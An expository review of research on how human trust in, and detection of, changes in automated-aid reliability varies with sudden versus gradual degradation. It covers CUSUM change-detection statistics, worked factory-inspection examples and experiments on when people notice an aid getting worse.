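# Gradual and sudden changes in automation reliability and their effect on trust

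## Trust, reliability and the ways reliability can change

Automated aids advise people or take over part of a task, such as flagging suspicious ships, recommending diagnoses or suggesting code. An aid's reliability is the proportion of its outputs that are correct over a stated run of cases. It changes with weather, worn sensors, unfamiliar data and software updates, and users usually have to infer the change from scattered errors. Research on how their trust responds began in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and has since spread to AI systems.

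Suppose an inspector in an electronics factory looks at photographs of circuit boards, and a program marks each board as sound or defective. The program is right 90% of the time. Its reliability could then change in three ways. It could drop suddenly if new lamps are installed over the line one night and change how the photographs look, so that from the next morning the program is right only 70% of the time. It could fall gradually to the same 70% as the camera lens clouds over, losing a tenth of a percentage point per board over 200 boards. Or it could rise to 99% when the supplier installs a better version. In each case, the inspector sees only the program's marks, most of which are right. The number of mistakes per hundred boards changes from about ten to thirty, or to one, but she learns of a mistake only if somebody tests the board afterwards.

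If nobody tells her, the clouding lens and the new lamps both cause silent degradation, a loss of reliability that the system does not signal. The detection lag is the number of boards, or the time, between the start of a change and when she notices it.

### Belief, attitude and behaviour

A reliability figure such as 90% is hard to interpret without knowing the run of cases it was calculated from. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. In one condition the adviser was 90% reliable over the first 40 ships. It was right on all eight ships in one batch and on seven of eight in each of the other four, so its reliability was not 90% in any single batch. A reliability figure also counts all errors equally, even when some are more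 serious than others. A defective board that the program passes and a sound board that it rejects each count as one error.

Perceived reliability is the user's own estimate of how often the aid is correct. The ship experiments measured it directly by having students move a slider after each ship to show the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the adviser's next answer would be correct. This estimate is a belief, so it can be wrong by a definite amount. An inspector who thinks the program is right 85% of the time, when it is right 70% of the time, overestimates its reliability by 15 points. The learning rate is the share of each new surprise by which a person adjusts the current estimate. If the inspector's estimate is 90% and she then sees a mistake, which counts as 0, the surprise is 90 points. With a learning rate of 0.1, she lowers her estimate by 9 points, to 81%.

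Trust differs from this estimate. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) described it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Much later work uses this definition. Earlier researchers had treated trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the risky act itself. To separate these meanings, Lee and See borrowed a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust, as an attitude, comes between what the user believes about the machine and what the user does with it. Researchers usually measure it with a rating, for instance by asking how far a person agrees with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system".

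Dependence is what the user does with the aid's output. Lee and See call it reliance, but some researchers keep that word for responses to alarms, and Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, chose the broader term. In their procedure, each person answers alone, sees the aid's recommendation and answers again. Dependence is the fraction of cases in which the person switched, out of those in which the first answer and the recommendation differed. If the inspector disagrees with the program on 40 boards and changes her answer on 30 of them, her dependence is 0.75. The measure does not account for whether switching was wise, and it excludes boards on which her first answer matched the program's.

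Calibration is the match between the aid's actual reliability and the user's trust or perceived reliability. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do, and "distrust" for trust that falls short. Researchers can check the calibration of perceived reliability by subtracting one percentage from the other. They cannot compare trust with reliability as directly, because a rating of 70 on an agreement scale does not mean the user thinks the aid is right 70% of the time. They can still check whether the rating moves when reliability moves, in the right direction and without much delay. Lee and See use the term "temporal specificity" for how promptly trust responds. Trust with high temporal specificity follows moment-to-moment changes in the machine's performance, while trust with low temporal specificity reflects only long-term changes.

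People keep using aids they have limited confidence in. In *Understanding Is Key*, a 2018 study, railway signallers reported neutral overall trust in ARS, the automated system they worked with. They all agreed that it performed well in normal running, strongly disagreed that it worked well during disruption, and mostly thought it less competent than themselves, yet they did not disable it altogether. One likely reason is that using an aid saves effort. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 paper, people often rely on imperfect aids to keep mental resources free for other tasks. The inspector with fifty boards waiting may likewise follow a program she says she distrusts.

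Lee and See point out that an operator may also trust a machine and intend to use it, but not have time to engage it. In Holland and colleagues' staircase experiment, people's switching followed the aid's reliability while their trust ratings stayed flat. It is therefore risky to infer unchanged behaviour from flat trust ratings, or trust from steady use.

### Causes and shapes of change

How abruptly reliability changes often depends on the cause. A software update can alter it between one case and the next. Sensors and machines wear out gradually, and faster if they are poorly maintained. Changes caused by weather can be temporary. Strickland and colleagues mention the effect of weather on systems that help air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, and also list sensor noise and cyber attacks as causes. A model that learned from data can also become less reliable when the world changes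 and no longer matches its training data. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the example of payment fraud, in which thieves shift from stolen cards to virtual cards and bots while the detector still checks for the old patterns.

Most of the changes in reliability that these causes produce take one of four shapes. In the table, the laboratory versions of the step and the dip come from the ship experiments, and the laboratory version of the staircase comes from Holland and colleagues.

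| Shape | The inspection program | Laboratory version |
|---|---|---|
| Step change: happens all at once and then lasts | 90% on Monday, 70% from Tuesday onwards | 90% for 40 ships, then 75% for the remaining 80 |
| Drift: spread over many cases, in either direction | 90% to 70% over 200 boards, a little with each board | Usually replaced by a staircase |
| Staircase change: a series of small steps between blocks of trials | 85%, 80%, 75% and 70% in successive blocks of 50 boards | 100% down to 50%, or 50% up to 100%, in steps of 10 points every 50 trials |
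| Temporary dip: a fall followed by a return | 70% for 40 boards, then 90% again | 90%, then 30%, 50% or 70% for 40 ships, then 90% again |

Machine-learning researchers use the word "drift" more widely. They define concept drift as any change over time in P(X, y), the joint probability of a model's inputs X and the correct labels y. Khan and Sadaoui divide it into sudden, gradual, incremental and recurrent kinds. A psychologist would call the sudden kind a step change, but *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), an overview of detection methods, lists "stepwise drift" as another name for the incremental kind, in which the new state replaces the old one slowly and continuously. Concept drift is also a change in the data, which need not alter the success rate. For example, the mix of boards on the line could change completely while the program went on being right 90% of the time.

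That literature's distinction between incremental and gradual drift does matter to users. In incremental drift, conditions pass through intermediate stages, as when a clouding lens makes every photograph slightly worse than the last. In gradual drift, old and new conditions occur side by side and the new ones become more common. Suppose the factory phases in a new design of board, and the program is right 50% of the time on new boards and still 90% of the time on old ones. Once the new boards make up half the stream, overall reliability is 70%, the same as with the clouded lens. But here, if the inspector spots the pattern, she can keep following the program on old boards and check the new ones herself. The railway signallers may have done something similar, using ARS in normal running and taking over when trains were disrupted.

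A temporary dip differs from a step change only in what happens later, so users cannot tell which one has begun when reliability first falls. Lee and See make the same distinction between acute failures, after which the machine regains its earlier capability, and chronic failures, such as software bugs, which persist. Experimenters can also vary when a dip occurs. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people operate a robot in scenarios with different periods of low reliability to see how each drop affected trust and the use of the robot's autonomy.

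How long a loss lasts also affects how to score its consequences. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, measures people's performance against their own level before the aid got worse, and records both the deepest shortfall and the average shortfall over the whole period. If a person's performance falls to 80% of its earlier level for 20 cases out of 200 and then recovers fully, the deepest shortfall is 20% and the average is 2%. If performance falls just as far at the start and stays there, both are 20%.

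### Size, direction, announcement and feedback

Changes in reliability that have the same shape can differ in size, and the level reliability falls to matters as well as the size of the fall. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* estimates that an aid may leave people doing worse than they would without it once its reliability drops below 70 to 75%. A loss of 20 points takes a 90% reliable program to 70%, the bottom of that range, but leaves a 99% reliable program at 79%, still above it. The threshold is only a rough guide, since an inspector who is nearly always right by herself has less to gain from any program.

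A program that is right 90% of the time can get worse by 20 percentage points but can improve by at most 10, so a fair comparison of worsening with improvement has to start below 90%. Lee and See suggested that trust might show hysteresis, meaning that it responds to changes in the machine's capability with a delay that depends on whether capability is rising or falling.

Changes in reliability also differ in what users are told about them. A supplier can announce an update, say only that reliability may vary, or say nothing. In one of the ship experiments, the students learned at the start that the adviser's historical record was 90%, but nobody warned them of the drop that followed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier findings that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and that merely telling users about an update can help repair trust after failures.

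Feedback, or whether the user sees the correct answer afterwards, varies just as much. Participants in the ship experiments saw the correct answer after every case. The inspector may learn it only when a customer returns a faulty board. With some machines, feedback depends on whether the person is using them. A person can watch a program highlight targets while ignoring its advice, but Lee and See observe that an operator can see how good an automatic pump controller is only while it is running the pump. An operator who has gone back to manual control therefore cannot see the controller improve.

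Experiments often vary several of these properties at once. In Holland and colleagues' staircase experiment, every step coincided with a move to a new imaginary survey site, and participants could have taken the move itself as a sign that conditions had changed. In one ship experiment, reliability fell from 90% to 75% for some students and rose from 60% to 75% for others, so the groups differed in starting level as well as direction. Another experiment came closer to isolating a single property, the size of the drop. All three groups began with an adviser that was 90% reliable, and its reliability fell by 20, 40 or 60 points, at the same point and for the same length of time in each group.

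The effect of a change's shape (sudden or gradual) on trust is harder to isolate. The inspection program's reliability starts and ends at the same levels whether it falls overnight or slides slowly, and the inspector is told nothing in either case. But over the 200 boards, the program makes about 60 mistakes after the overnight fall and about 40 during the slide, because its reliability averages 80% during the slide. If the inspector trusts the program less at board 200 after the sudden fall than after the slide, the cause may be the suddenness or the 20 extra mistakes.

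### One rating or a series of ratings

Most older studies could not show how trust responds to changes in reliability. Many gave each group an aid with one fixed reliability and compared the groups. This design can show that people trust a 90% reliable aid more than a 70% reliable one, but not how a person's trust changes when an aid drops from 90% to 70%. Most also measured trust only once, with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) call this the snapshot view in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*.

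Two inspectors could both rate their trust at 60 after the last board, even if one lost confidence on the first morning and never regained it while the other stayed at 90 until the final twenty boards. Their ratings would not show when trust fell or how long the detection lag was. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, add that a rating after the run is less sensitive to inertia in trust and is open to the primacy-recency effect, the tendency to give the first and last events too much weight in memory.

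Repeated ratings show how trust changes over time as well as where it ends up. Lee and Moray collected a rating after every trial in their simulated-plant experiments of the early 1990s. Yang and colleagues did the same with 75 people over 40 picture-recognition trials, and defined a trust adjustment as each rating minus the one before it. Holland and colleagues asked for a rating every ten trials. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, by Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024), 65 people commanding a remote robot arm in a simulated space station could rate their trust at any moment. When ratings are ten trials apart, researchers can only place a loss of trust somewhere within those ten trials. But asking very frequently may keep people thinking about the aid's mistakes in a way that ordinary work does not.

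Repeated trust ratings are also of limited help if the aid's reliability never changes. In the study by Yang and colleagues, reliability stayed at 70%, 80% or 90% for each participant, so the data show how trust reacts to a single error but not how it reacts when errors become more common. To follow trust through such a change, an experiment has to vary the aid's reliability while each participant uses it and measure trust repeatedly.

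Findings about trust can depend on when it is measured, even when nobody manipulates reliability. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students using GitHub Copilot, an AI system that suggests code. After a lecture session with Copilot, 49.3% of the students trusted it more than before and 16.9% trusted it less. Falls in trust became more common after the students used it on a longer project. Among those whose trust had risen at first, 48.6% trusted it even more after the project and 40.0% trusted it less. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), most empirical work on AI-assisted decisions still takes place within single sessions and measures trust and reliance immediately afterwards, which leaves little direct evidence on declines that take weeks or months.

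## How quickly a change in reliability could be detected at all

Part of the detection lag comes from chance. A program that is right 90% of the time still makes three or more mistakes in about one in fourteen runs of ten boards, so one such run is weak evidence that its reliability has dropped. Statisticians study this part of the lag by imagining an ideal observer. In the circuit-board factory, she would know the program's reliability before and after the change, but not when the change happens. She would learn after every board whether the program was right, and she would make no errors in calculation. Her lag is a benchmark for the lags that researchers measure in people.

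### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the program's reliability drops from 90% to 70%. A mistake is then three times as likely as before (30% against 10%), so each mistake is evidence that the drop has happened. A correct answer is slightly less likely (70% against 90%), so each one is weaker evidence that it has not. The log-likelihood ratio puts both on one scale by taking the natural logarithm of the outcome's probability after the drop divided by its probability before. A mistake scores ln(0.3/0.1), or 1.10, and a correct answer scores ln(0.7/0.9), or −0.25. The observer can add up the scores of successive outcomes. A total of 4.6, or ln 100, means the outcomes are 100 times as likely under the new reliability as under the old.

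A plain running total would work badly. During a long spell at 90%, correct answers would drag it far below zero, and the mistakes after a drop would first have to cancel that deficit. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by resetting the total to zero whenever it would turn negative. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, give the version for right and wrong outcomes. With p₀ as the old error rate and p₁ as the new one, the total W after case n is

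$$W_n = \max(0,\ W_{n-1} + \ell_n)$$

where the score ℓ is ln(p₁/p₀) after a mistake and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) after a correct answer. The total starts at zero, and the observer raises the alarm when it reaches a threshold h. With a threshold of 4.6, two mistakes in a row lift the total from zero to 2.20, four correct answers bring it down to 1.19, and another mistake takes it to 2.29. Five mistakes in a row always trigger the alarm.

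Page developed CUSUM as a practical tool for quality control, and the proofs came later, according to *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012). Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM approaches the shortest possible detection lag as false alarms become rarer. Moustakides then proved it exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, the average lag under the least favourable circumstances.

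### The lag after a step change

After the drop to 70%, three outcomes in ten are mistakes on average, so the average score per case is 0.3 × 1.099 − 0.7 × 0.251, or 0.154. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and old error rates:

$$D = p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

After reliability drops, an observer who needs 4.6 units of evidence and gains an average of 0.154 per case needs about 30 cases to detect the change. The expected lag is roughly h/D, where h is the evidence needed and D is the average gain per case. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives this formula for cases where false alarms are rare. Before the drop, the average score is −0.116, so the total keeps falling back towards zero.

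The table applies the formula to several changes, with the same threshold of 4.6. The last column counts the mistakes beyond those the program would have made anyway.

| Change in reliability | Average evidence per case | Cases to detection | Extra mistakes by then |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% to 70% | 0.154 | 30 | 6 |
| 90% to 80% | 0.044 | 104 | 10 |
| 90% to 85% | 0.012 | 376 | 19 |
| 75% to 70% | 0.006 | 719 | 36 |
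| 70% to 90% | 0.116 | 40 | none |

Halving the drop makes the lag about three and a half times as long. For small changes, the evidence per case is close to the square of the change divided by 2p₀(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the reliability before the change. Because of the denominator, a drop from 75% to 70% takes almost twice as long to detect as one from 90% to 85%. Mistakes are already common at 75%, and their number varies more by chance, so a five-point drop in reliability is harder to see.

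By the same arithmetic, the ship experiments' drops of 20, 40 and 60 points from 90% reliability take about 30, 9 and 4 to 5 cases to detect. Larger drops were therefore much easier to detect, but all three were detectable within the 40 ships for which the low reliability lasted.

These figures are more useful for comparing changes than as strict minimums. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) reports simulations of 20,000 sequences for each of many changes in an error rate, with thresholds set to give a false alarm about every 500 cases. A CUSUM with the correct rates detected a drop in reliability from 90% to 80% after 43.9 cases on average, and one from 90% to 70% after 19.5. The formula with h = ln 500 gives 140 and 40. These are higher partly because a threshold of ln 500 guarantees an average of at least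 500 cases between false alarms and usually gives many more, so a lower threshold is enough.

### The lag during a drift

After a sudden drop in reliability, every case adds the same amount of evidence on average, but early in a gradual decline each case adds almost none, and the amount increases as the loss grows. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, extended the theory to gradual changes. Their method sums the divergence case by case, using the error rate at each point, and the lag is roughly the number of cases needed for the sum to reach the threshold.

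Suppose the clouding lens lowers the program's reliability by 0.1 percentage points per board, starting from 90%, and the observer knows the rate of decline and the error rate to expect at each board after any possible start. The first 50 boards supply only about 0.2 of the 4.6 units she needs. The total reaches 4.6 after about 147 boards, when reliability is near 75%, and the last 50 of those boards supply about 3.2 units. By then the program has made about 11 more mistakes than it would have at 90%.

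The drift takes almost five times as long to detect as the 20-point step and leads to nearly twice as many extra mistakes. The 5-point step leads to 19 extra mistakes, compared with 11 for the drift, because it stays small and each board adds little evidence, however long the step lasts. A continuing drift eventually becomes easy to detect. If the lens clouds half as fast, detection takes about 230 boards instead of 147, but reliability has fallen only to about 78.5% by then, and the extra mistakes rise only from 11 to 13.

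The ranking by extra mistakes depends partly on using one threshold for every change, because a test for a small change then gives fewer false alarms than a test for a large one. In simulations by Ross and colleagues with roughly equal false-alarm rates, the 20-point step leads to 3.9 extra mistakes and the 10-point step to 4.4, compared with 6 and 10 in the table. Equal false-alarm rates would also narrow the gap between the 5-point step and the drift, and might close it. Comparisons of sudden and gradual changes therefore have to match the sizes of the changes, because otherwise a difference caused by size may look like an effect of suddenness.

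### Losses and gains

An improvement from 70% to 90% takes about 40 cases to detect, a third longer than a decline from 90% to 70%. Evidence for an improvement comes from correct answers, but each adds only 0.25, while each mistake subtracts 1.10. Even with no mistakes, detecting the improvement takes 19 cases, whereas five mistakes in a row are enough to detect the decline.

But some gains are quicker to detect than losses of the same size. Starting from 80%, an improvement to 90% takes about 126 cases to detect, and a fall to 70% takes about 163. The number of mistakes varies less by chance when reliability is near 100%, so 90% is easier to tell apart from 80% than 70% is. The supplier's update that raises the program from 90% to 99% takes about 65 cases to detect, while an equal loss, from 90% to 81%, takes about 126.

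This affects experiments that compare how people respond to worsening and improving aids. In the ship experiment with changes in both directions, the formula gives about 50 cases to detect the fall from 90% to 75%, and about 92 to detect the rise from 60% to 75%. Even a perfect observer would therefore be slower to detect the improvement. If students were slower too, that would not by itself show a bias against noticing improvements.

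### False alarms and the size of the change

An observer who lowers the threshold detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a measurement whose average rises by a tenth of its standard deviation at observation 500. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 signals 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would signal sooner after the change, but it has already given a false alarm at observation 112.

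A high threshold is better when mistakes do little harm. A threshold of h guarantees an average of at least e^h cases between false alarms, according to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), whereas the lag grows only in proportion to h. Raising the threshold from ln 100 to ln 1,000 makes the guaranteed average ten times as large but lengthens the lag by half. The lag rises from 30 cases to 45 for the 20-point drop, and from 376 to about 565 for the 5-point drop, which is a substantial delay for an inspector who handles fifty boards a day.

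The observer must also choose what size of change to look for. In a CUSUM built to detect a drop from 90% to 70%, the total rises on average only when reliability is below about 81%. If reliability falls to 85%, mistakes rise from 10% to 15% of answers, but the correct answers still pull the total back towards zero, so the test signals only if mistakes happen to cluster. During the lens drift, the first 86 boards would on average add nothing to the total with this test. A test built for a smaller drop is more sensitive to small losses but slower to respond to large ones.

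Tests that ignore earlier results are even worse at detecting small changes. The Shewhart chart, an older quality-control tool, compares only the latest measurement or batch with a fixed limit, much as an inspector might react only to an unusually bad morning. In an example with escalator maintenance data, *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) reports that a cumulative test gave strong evidence of a lasting shift by the 16th observation, while a Shewhart chart never signalled, even with a limit loose enough to allow a false alarm every 50 observations. For outcomes that are either right or wrong, Reynolds and Stoumbos found that a CUSUM updated after every item detects changes substantially faster than a Shewhart chart of batches.

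### When the observer knows less

The calculations so far assume that mistakes are independent, so one mistake does not make the next more likely. On a real line, a badly printed batch might cause several in a row. Mousavi and Reynolds studied a process with a 1% defect rate and a CUSUM tuned to detect a rise to 2.5%. When successive outcomes were independent, the CUSUM averaged 29,249 items between false alarms. With a correlation of only 0.10 between neighbouring outcomes, it averaged 12,661. The observer can raise the threshold to make false alarms as rare as before, but would then take longer to detect a real change. Changing the scores to allow for the correlation works better.

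She may also not know how large the change will be. Lorden's test for this case uses whichever new error rate fits the data best. He showed that its lag is still about h/D when false alarms are rare (*Beyond boundaries*, 2024, a survey of his work). Liang and colleagues prove a similar result for drifts of unknown slope.

Scoring the evidence badly delays detection more. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) applied the theory to detectors that check a language model's output token by token (a token is a word or part of one) for the point where fabricated content begins. The detectors' features carried about 3.5 units of evidence per token, so a threshold of ln 100 implies a lag of about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. With the missed cases included, the average was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin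 traced much of the gap to the scores, which captured less than a quarter of the available evidence.

Not knowing the starting reliability can delay detection just as much. Ross and colleagues tested a method that has to learn the old error rate from the data. When reliability fell from 90% to 80% after 300 cases, the method took about 56 cases to detect the drop, not many more than the 44 needed by a CUSUM given both rates. When the fall came after only 50 cases, it took 163. Assuming the wrong starting reliability caused an even longer delay. A CUSUM built for a fall from 80% to 70% took 497 cases to signal the fall from 90% to 80%, about as long as its normal wait for a false alarm, because its baseline was 80%. A person who has just started using an aid, or who expected it to be worse than it was, has a similar handicap.

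The inspector's greatest disadvantage is that she rarely sees the outcomes. If somebody tests one board in ten, chosen at random, evidence arrives a tenth as fast, so the lag for the 20-point drop grows from 30 boards to about 300, and the extra mistakes from 6 to about 60. If the test results arrive a week late, the lag grows by a week's production. If she hears only about faulty boards that customers return, she may never learn of the sound boards that the program rejects. Even an observer who calculates perfectly will not detect a change that produces only wrong rejections if nobody checks them.

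## How quickly people notice that an aid has changed

How long an ideal observer takes to notice a change depends on the evidence and on how many false alarms the observer will accept. For a person, it also depends on attention and memory. The most direct way to measure a person's delay is to change an aid's reliability without announcing it and ask the person to press a button when they think it has changed. Two experiments did this. One lowered an inspection aid's reliability by 5 or 10 percentage points, and the other changed a simulated robot's reliability by 25 or 50 points.

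### Reporting a small loss

In the inspection experiment by Tan, Xu and Ma, whose task is close to the circuit-board inspector's job, 60 people checked smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid, each working through 12 scenarios. Each scenario began with a training phase, usually of 60 trials, in which participants learned how reliable the aid was. It was right 75% of the time in half the scenarios and 90% in the other half. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability was either unchanged or 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Its errors were either false alarms, in which it marked a clean screen as scratched, or misses, in which it passed a scratched one. Participants checked each of the aid's outputs and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that its reliability had fallen and stayed down.

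People reported larger losses of reliability sooner and more accurately. They were slower but more accurate when the aid had started at 90% reliability than when it had started at 75%. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) then reanalysed the same button presses to estimate how large a loss has to be before people report it within a given number of trials.

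They first recorded, for every scenario, whether the participant had pressed the button by trial 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Someone who pressed at trial 50 counts as not having reported at 20 and 40, and as having reported at 60, 80 and 100. The 720 scenarios gave 3,600 of these yes-or-no entries. The researchers then fitted a logistic model, which assumes that the log-odds of a report (the logarithm of the probability of reporting divided by the probability of not reporting) rise in a straight line with the size of the loss:

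$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{loss}$$

Here α is the log-odds that a person reports a change when nothing has changed, and β is the amount each percentage point of lost reliability adds. Both depend on the starting reliability and on how long people have been watching. The log-odds are zero when half the people have reported a change, which happens at a loss of −α/β points. With a starting reliability of 75% and 100 trials, α is −0.788 and β is 0.312, so this loss is 2.5 points.

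| Trials watched | Loss needed for half to report, 75% start | Loss needed for half to report, 90% start |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| 60 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 80 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

Nobody in the experiment saw a loss of more than 10 points, so the two values at 20 trials (18.2 and 15.7) are extrapolated well beyond the tested range. By trial 20, the fitted curves give a report rate of only about 14% even for the 10-point loss. The 75% value at 40 trials is also an extrapolation, but only slightly beyond the tested range. The thresholds for the two starting levels are too close to tell apart until trial 80.

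In the same model, half the reports of a 10-point loss in reliability had come in by about trial 40, regardless of where the aid started. Reports of a 5-point loss were slower when the aid started out more reliable. Half had come in by about trial 70 when it started at 75% and by about trial 90 when it started at 90%.

Forty trials is quick. It is close to the average of 44 cases that a CUSUM test took to detect a drop from 90% to 80% in simulations by Ross and colleagues. People had an advantage over the test because they could compare the monitored trials with the training phase, whereas a CUSUM has to allow for a change at any moment. Even so, people who are watching for a drop of this size do not seem hopelessly slow to notice it.

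The reanalysis pools false alarms and misses, so its thresholds cannot be used to tell which kind of error people notice sooner. Its confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because the model accounts for differences between people but not for the overlap among the five entries from each scenario. A scenario that counts as reported at trial 40 must also count as reported at every later window, so those entries largely repeat each other.

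### Sensitivity and readiness to report

An inspector may report a fall in reliability early because she is good at telling a worse program from an unlucky run of boards, an ability psychologists call sensitivity. She may also report early because she needs little evidence to decide that something has changed. This readiness to report works like a lower CUSUM threshold, bringing quicker reports but more false ones. Sensitivity and readiness can both explain early reports of real losses, so researchers need to check how often she reports a loss when nothing has changed to tell the two apart.

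A third of the scenarios in the scratch experiment contained no loss. The table shows the probability that a typical participant had pressed the button by 100 trials, calculated from the fitted values of α and β.

| Starting reliability | No loss | 5-point loss | 10-point loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% |

Participants reported the 5-point loss more often when the aid started at 75% than when it started at 90%, but they also reported a nonexistent loss more than three times as often. The difference between the report rates for real and nonexistent losses was larger with the 90% start, at about 47 percentage points versus 37 for the 5-point loss and about 85 versus 60 for the 10-point loss. Each point of loss also increased the odds of a report more with the 90% start (by a factor of 1.67) than with the 75% start (1.37), and the confidence intervals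 for the two slopes do not overlap.

The threshold is lower at 75% partly because people were more ready to report a loss. If they had been as reluctant to report a non-existent loss at 75% as they were at 90%, and each point of loss had still added 0.312 to the log-odds, the 75% threshold at 100 trials would have been 7.6 points, compared with 4.6 points at 90%.

Tan and colleagues suggest that a good early record gives people a stronger expectation of an aid and makes them more cautious about reporting a change, so they put its first mistakes down to chance. The 9% rate of false reports fits this caution. People told real losses from imaginary ones better with the 90% start, which is evidence against the idea that a reliable aid dulls their perception of change. Their caution added about 20 trials before half of them reported the 5-point loss, but it also made false reports less likely.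 When half had reported that loss, a typical participant's chance of having reported a non-existent one was about 7% with the 90% start and about 19% with the 75% start.

The better discrimination at 90% may need no psychological explanation. Even the ideal observer finds a 5-point loss harder to detect at 75% than at 90%, because the number of mistakes varies more by chance at 75%. Over 100 trials, the five extra mistakes amount to 1.7 standard deviations at 90% but only 1.2 at 75%.

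False reports also help explain why the thresholds fall so steeply with time. With the 75% start, a typical participant's chance of having reported a non-existent loss was about 2% by trial 20, 14% by trial 60 and 31% by trial 100. If β had stayed at its trial-20 value while α rose as it did over those trials, the threshold would still have dropped from 18.2 points to 3.5. On the same trend, by about trial 150 half the participants would have reported a non-existent loss, and the threshold would have been zero. Watching for longer let people gather more evidence, but it also gave them more time to be misled by a bad run, and they could not withdraw a mistaken report because the button press was final.

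Tan and colleagues recommend lowering the threshold for noticing subtle losses in reliability, for instance by showing users a summary of the aid's past performance. Such a summary might well make users more sensitive to real changes, but a display that only made them nervous would also lower the threshold. A trial of such a display therefore has to include periods in which nothing changes, to measure how often users report a change that didn't happen.

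A simple check of whether people notice changes is to subtract their rate of false reports from their rate of correct ones, because someone who presses at random scores zero however often they press. *The Sense of Confidence during Probabilistic Learning* used this score in a study of people following sequences whose underlying probabilities sometimes jumped. Participants scored 0.23, so they were detecting real jumps, though far from perfectly. The task did not involve automation and its jumps were of a different kind, so the figure cannot serve as a standard for the scratch inspectors.

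The more often aids get worse, the readier people should be to report a loss of reliability. In the scratch experiment, eight of every twelve scenarios contained a loss, so it made sense to press the button on fairly weak evidence. A factory inspector would see losses less often. Suppose a 5-point loss affected only one in twenty runs of 100 boards, and she was as ready to report as a typical participant. Only about one in ten of her reports would be right if the program had been 75% reliable, and about one in four if it had been 90% reliable. After a few wasted calls to the supplier, she would probably become more cautious, and then she would be slower to report a real loss.

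People also differed a great deal. The standard deviation between participants was 1.9 on the log-odds scale, which is more than the shift in α between the two starting levels (about 1.6). With the 75% start and no loss, someone one standard deviation more ready to press the button than the typical participant had a 75% chance of pressing it within 100 trials, while someone one standard deviation less ready had a 6% chance. It would therefore help a supervisor to know which inspector reported that the program seems worse.

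### Noticing a change and understanding it

The "Failure" button combined two judgements, that something had changed and that it had changed for the worse. An inspector may sense that the program is behaving differently before she can say whether it is better or worse, let alone how reliable it now is. Noticing a change might be enough to make her check more boards, but she needs to understand the change to decide whether to keep following the program.

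Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024), in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, measured when people noticed a change separately from when they felt they understood the new reliability level. Twenty students wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a robot arm sort coloured objects from a conveyor belt into two coloured bins. Each pick took four seconds, and participants could see whether the object had gone into the right bin. The robot was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Participants watched until they felt they understood this starting level, then pressed a button, after which the robot either switched to another of the three levels or stayed at the same one. They pressed again when they noticed a change, and a third time when they felt confident about the new level, and then said whether reliability had gone up or down. At each step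 after the first, they could instead answer that nothing had changed.

Each of the nine combinations of starting and final level came up three times. The researchers mixed in ten trials at random levels to stop participants from learning the three values. They also gave the robot a different look, sound and way of moving each time, so that people would treat it as a new machine.

Participants noticed a change after a median of four or five picks and felt they understood it after five to seven. The median gap between the press for noticing and the press for understanding was 3.6 seconds, less than one pick, so in half the trials people saw at most about one more outcome before they felt they understood the change. In a quarter of trials, the gap was longer than 11.8 seconds, or about three picks. Furuya and colleagues also report a test showing that the average gap exceeded zero, but this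 adds little because the second press could not come before the first.

Participants were often mistaken when they felt they understood. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33% of the time. Participants were right in 36% of trials in which nothing changed, 48% of those with a 25-point change and 67% of those with a 50-point change. When nothing had changed, they usually said that something had. Their score for the 25-point changes is about what a person would get by always reporting a change and guessing its direction at random. The final question tested only whether participants knew the direction of the change, not the new reliability, so we cannot tell how many of those who got the direction right also knew the level.

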